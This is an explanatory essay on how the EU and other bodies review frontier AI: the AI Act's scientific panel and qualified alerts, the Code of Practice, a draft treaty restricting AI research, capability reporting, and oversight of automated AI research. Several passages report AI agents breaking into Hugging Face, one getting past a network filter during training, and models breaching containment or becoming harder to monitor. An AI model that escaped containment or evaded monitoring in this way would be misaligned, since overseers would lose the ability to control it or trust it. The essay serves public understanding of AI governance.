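On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel on AI for two-year terms. The Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk to the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't have to.

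artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority. With the support of a third of the members, which means 20 people, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may refuse.

A qualified alert is like a notice ordering an exporter to stop a particular shipment, because it applies a general rule to one case before anyone has written a specific rule. It requires less proof than most catch-all clauses, since suspicion is enough. However, an alert must concern a model, so if a paper described a way to train dangerous models on cheap computers, the panel could advise the AI Office about it but could not issue an alert until someone had trained a model that way.

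Diplomats negotiating a scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention spent months on who would choose its experts. The EU avoided much of this debate by having the Commission choose its panel's members from applicants. At most three members can come from one country, and at least 80% must come from the EU and a few associated countries. According to the European Commission, most members work in universities, and their declarations of interests are public. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal on dangerous abilities of biological AI models.

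### A code that names four risks and asks for more

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess a model. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, sets out the steps. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed.

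The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code combines a short list of named risks, including biological weapons, with a requirement that developers look for other risks that could do damage on a similar scale. A company can't claim that it never thought about biological weapons, and it can't ignore a model that is very good at rigging financial markets just because the Code doesn't name that risk.

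The company itself searches for the unnamed risks, which is a weakness because finding one means more tests and perhaps a later launch. A busy company therefore has a reason not to look very hard. The chemical schedules have a similar problem with unlisted poisons, but a foreign government may have a reason to look for those.

The Code comes closer than the Act to reviewing research. As Pistillo points out, it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and outline the techniques they plan to use in developing it further over the next six months. Officials can read about some planned research in advance, though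 probably not in enough detail to judge an experiment.

Because the company makes the first decision, it matters who inside the company makes it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a signatory must assign to different people: overseeing risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report compares this division with practice in other industries where mistakes can kill people. If a company follows it, the manager who wants to launch a model shouldn't be the only person who checks whether the launch is safe.

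### What Brussels had done by December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

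After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own, the EU's questions became more specific. The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of them from the panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

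Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission needed to ask OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the companies had sent incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case a duty to report can't give the Commission that information.

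The panel met again on 23 November to plan its work on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention a qualified alert, and the panel doesn't appear to have issued one by early December. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate their models itself and can eventually fine the companies or take a model off the market.

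Virkkunen considers the Act sufficient to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Future Society and two other groups are less confident. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has started to buy some of the expertise this requires. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission gave contracts to METR and EquiStamp, which test AI systems, for tools to help officials judge risk, and to the research group Epoch AI for work on loss of control.

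### A treaty that would restrict research

Some researchers want governments to restrict research before there is a model to examine. The main proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would control AI chips, limit the size of training runs and restrict some research.

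The draft treaty would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced general AI, and research that would make the treaty hard to enforce. The second kind includes methods for training a model on many small, scattered computers, which inspectors would struggle to find. The draft aims to leave people free to build safe AI for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans.

The draft divides restricted research into controlled research, which officials monitor, and banned research. A technical body under the treaty would sort topics into these classes and could move them between the two. Its specialists could act much faster than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention because they could reclassify a topic without asking every government. Governments would have to trust the specialists with that power, though, and Russia's objections over the Novichoks suggest that some would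 object to decisions they disliked.

The draft relies on checks that it describes as non-invasive. Inspectors reviewing how chips are used could compare the work with a whitelist of approved uses. A new method or algorithm would be evidence of restricted research. Because inspectors would flag anything unlisted, nobody would have to predict which methods will be dangerous, as they would with a control list. However, a harmless new method would look just as suspicious as a dangerous one.

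*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines in more detail how to check compliance, and deliberately leaves open which research to restrict. It proposes focusing mainly on people and organisations that are relatively likely to carry out banned work, because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources to do it. Inspectors might then spend their time on a few hundred specialists instead of every computer science department.

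The most practical objection is that research leaves few traces. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, which inspectors can look for. A better training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, and a scientist who changes jobs takes it with her. MIRI's design includes monitoring chips, which solves part of this problem because researchers usually have to test an idea at large scale to know whether it works. But as methods improve, the tests may need fewer chips.

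The treaty also couldn't stop a government that openly broke it. The draft acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. It proposes diplomacy and economic sanctions as a first response, but these may not deter a government that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Scientists would object to being watched, and many would lose legitimate work. A technique that helps people understand what a model is doing may also help them build a better one, so a ban on improving models could also stop research into understanding them. The restrictions would last until the dangers had passed, which could take decades, and the governments that had gained control over a powerful technology would judge when that was. Much of the dispute is about how likely the danger is. Defenders of the draft believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, which would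 make these drawbacks small by comparison, while readers who think the danger remote will find them absurdly large.

According to the draft itself, governments aren't ready to adopt it, but they could start with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. Those steps make sense even to someone who opposes the ban, because governments can't judge whether they need one without knowing what the laboratories are doing.

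### Telling the government first

A government could also learn about dangerous AI abilities through confidential reporting, without restricting research. Supporters want an official coordinator to receive the reports and pass them to people who can respond. The idea is loosely based on how security researchers privately report flaws to manufacturers.

Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model can take over the controls of water pumps. It tells the coordinator, who warns the water supply agency and the firms that make the pumps. They fix the flaw, perhaps with the model's help, and the company then releases the model. An outsider could also report that a new version of a free protein design program had become much better at designing pathogens. That report wouldn't get the program off the internet, but it might give health officials time to prepare.

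The trigger here is what a model can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked, gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting flaws in computers, and evading human control. If the definitions are vague, companies that fear punishment for not reporting may report everything, while companies that doubt the law protects their reports may not report at all.

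California already requires something similar. As Pistillo notes, its Senate Bill 53 makes large developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their most advanced models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The law therefore covers unreleased models, which EU rules may or may not cover.

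A coordinator inside an intelligence agency could also have a conflict of interest, because the agency may want to use a newly discovered flaw to break into foreign computers rather than have it fixed. The National Security Agency had the same conflict when it reviewed cryptography papers in the 1980s, which is a good reason to put the coordinator outside such agencies.

### AI that does AI research

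In 2026, people inside and outside AI companies pressed in particular for review of the use of AI to automate AI research. If AI speeds up its own improvement, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests it has begun to do, reviewers will have less time to examine each new model. An open letter in July called for pacing this kind of development.

The companies then paused some of their own work after security incidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, OpenAI paused most work with tools on its most capable models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So developers can choose to pause even while competing, but each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

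OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants have long had to make them. Most review rules require an official to find a reason to stop a project, but this one would require the developer to justify going ahead. If a company approves its own safety case, the requirement mostly adds paperwork. An outside reviewer would need to know enough to spot what the company left out.

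On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

Two weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a firmer proposal. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public. The most advanced models would at first have no connection to outside networks. The proposal covers systems based on their ability to attack computers, but in practice it would apply to some automated AI research, since agents that write and run experiments are often good at hacking too.

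Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it. On 16 November, the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments, including the automation of AI research, to one of the EU's advisory bodies. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU has also renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of the US Congress will make one easier to reach.

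EU leaders held their first talks on AI in Dublin in November. Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* reports that Estonia and Finland asked for EU arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents, and that Mistral had opposed American calls to slow down. The leaders agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. As of early December, none of these efforts appears to have produced a binding rule specifically on automated AI research.

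Such a rule would be difficult to write because nearly every AI company now uses AI to write code, so "AI that helps with AI research" would cover them all. A narrower rule could apply when a system plans and runs more than a set number of experiments without a person approving them, or only when a company lets a system change the training of its own successor. Companies could avoid the first version by having an employee approve every experiment without checking it. Reviewers might notice this if they could see how quickly the approvals came.

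### Which designs need to see company research

| Design | What triggers review | Who decides | What follows | How the trigger changes | Access to company research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Training above 10^25 operations | The Commission | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission amends the figure | Little |
| EU criteria and alerts | A model's abilities, users or autonomy | The Commission, sometimes after an alert | The same duties | New criteria, or a decision on each model | Some |
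| Code of Practice | Four named risks and any others found | The developer, then the AI Office | Development continues only if risks are acceptable | Developers update their assessments | A good deal |
| Draft treaty | Research that advances frontier AI or weakens enforcement | A technical body | Monitoring or a ban | The body reclassifies topics | The most |
| Capability reports | A dangerous ability | Whoever finds it, then a coordinator | Warnings to defenders | Officials revise the definition | Test results |
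| White House accord | The companies' own controls | The companies and their auditors | Nothing binding | The companies agree on changes | Auditors only |

Checking the EU's threshold requires the least access, because an official can compare a developer's figure with its chip and electricity records without reading any research. Capability reports require only test results, but they depend on the company running the right tests. The scientific panel, the UN's AI panel and the International AI Safety Report can all start with public information, but the last two cannot ask a company for documents.

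Reviewers need much more information to judge research while it is under way. The Code provides some of it through company reports, and the draft treaty would need inspectors who understand the methods well enough to recognise a new one. Anyone who sees a valuable training method could leak or sell it, and a company would worry most about an inspector from a rival country. Officials could reduce this risk by examining records on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions. METR's study of Anthropic worked somewhat like this, but readers still had to take much of it on trust.

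Reviewers would need access to a company's internal logs more for automated AI research than for most subjects, because they can't tell from the finished model how much of the work that produced it ran without a person's approval.
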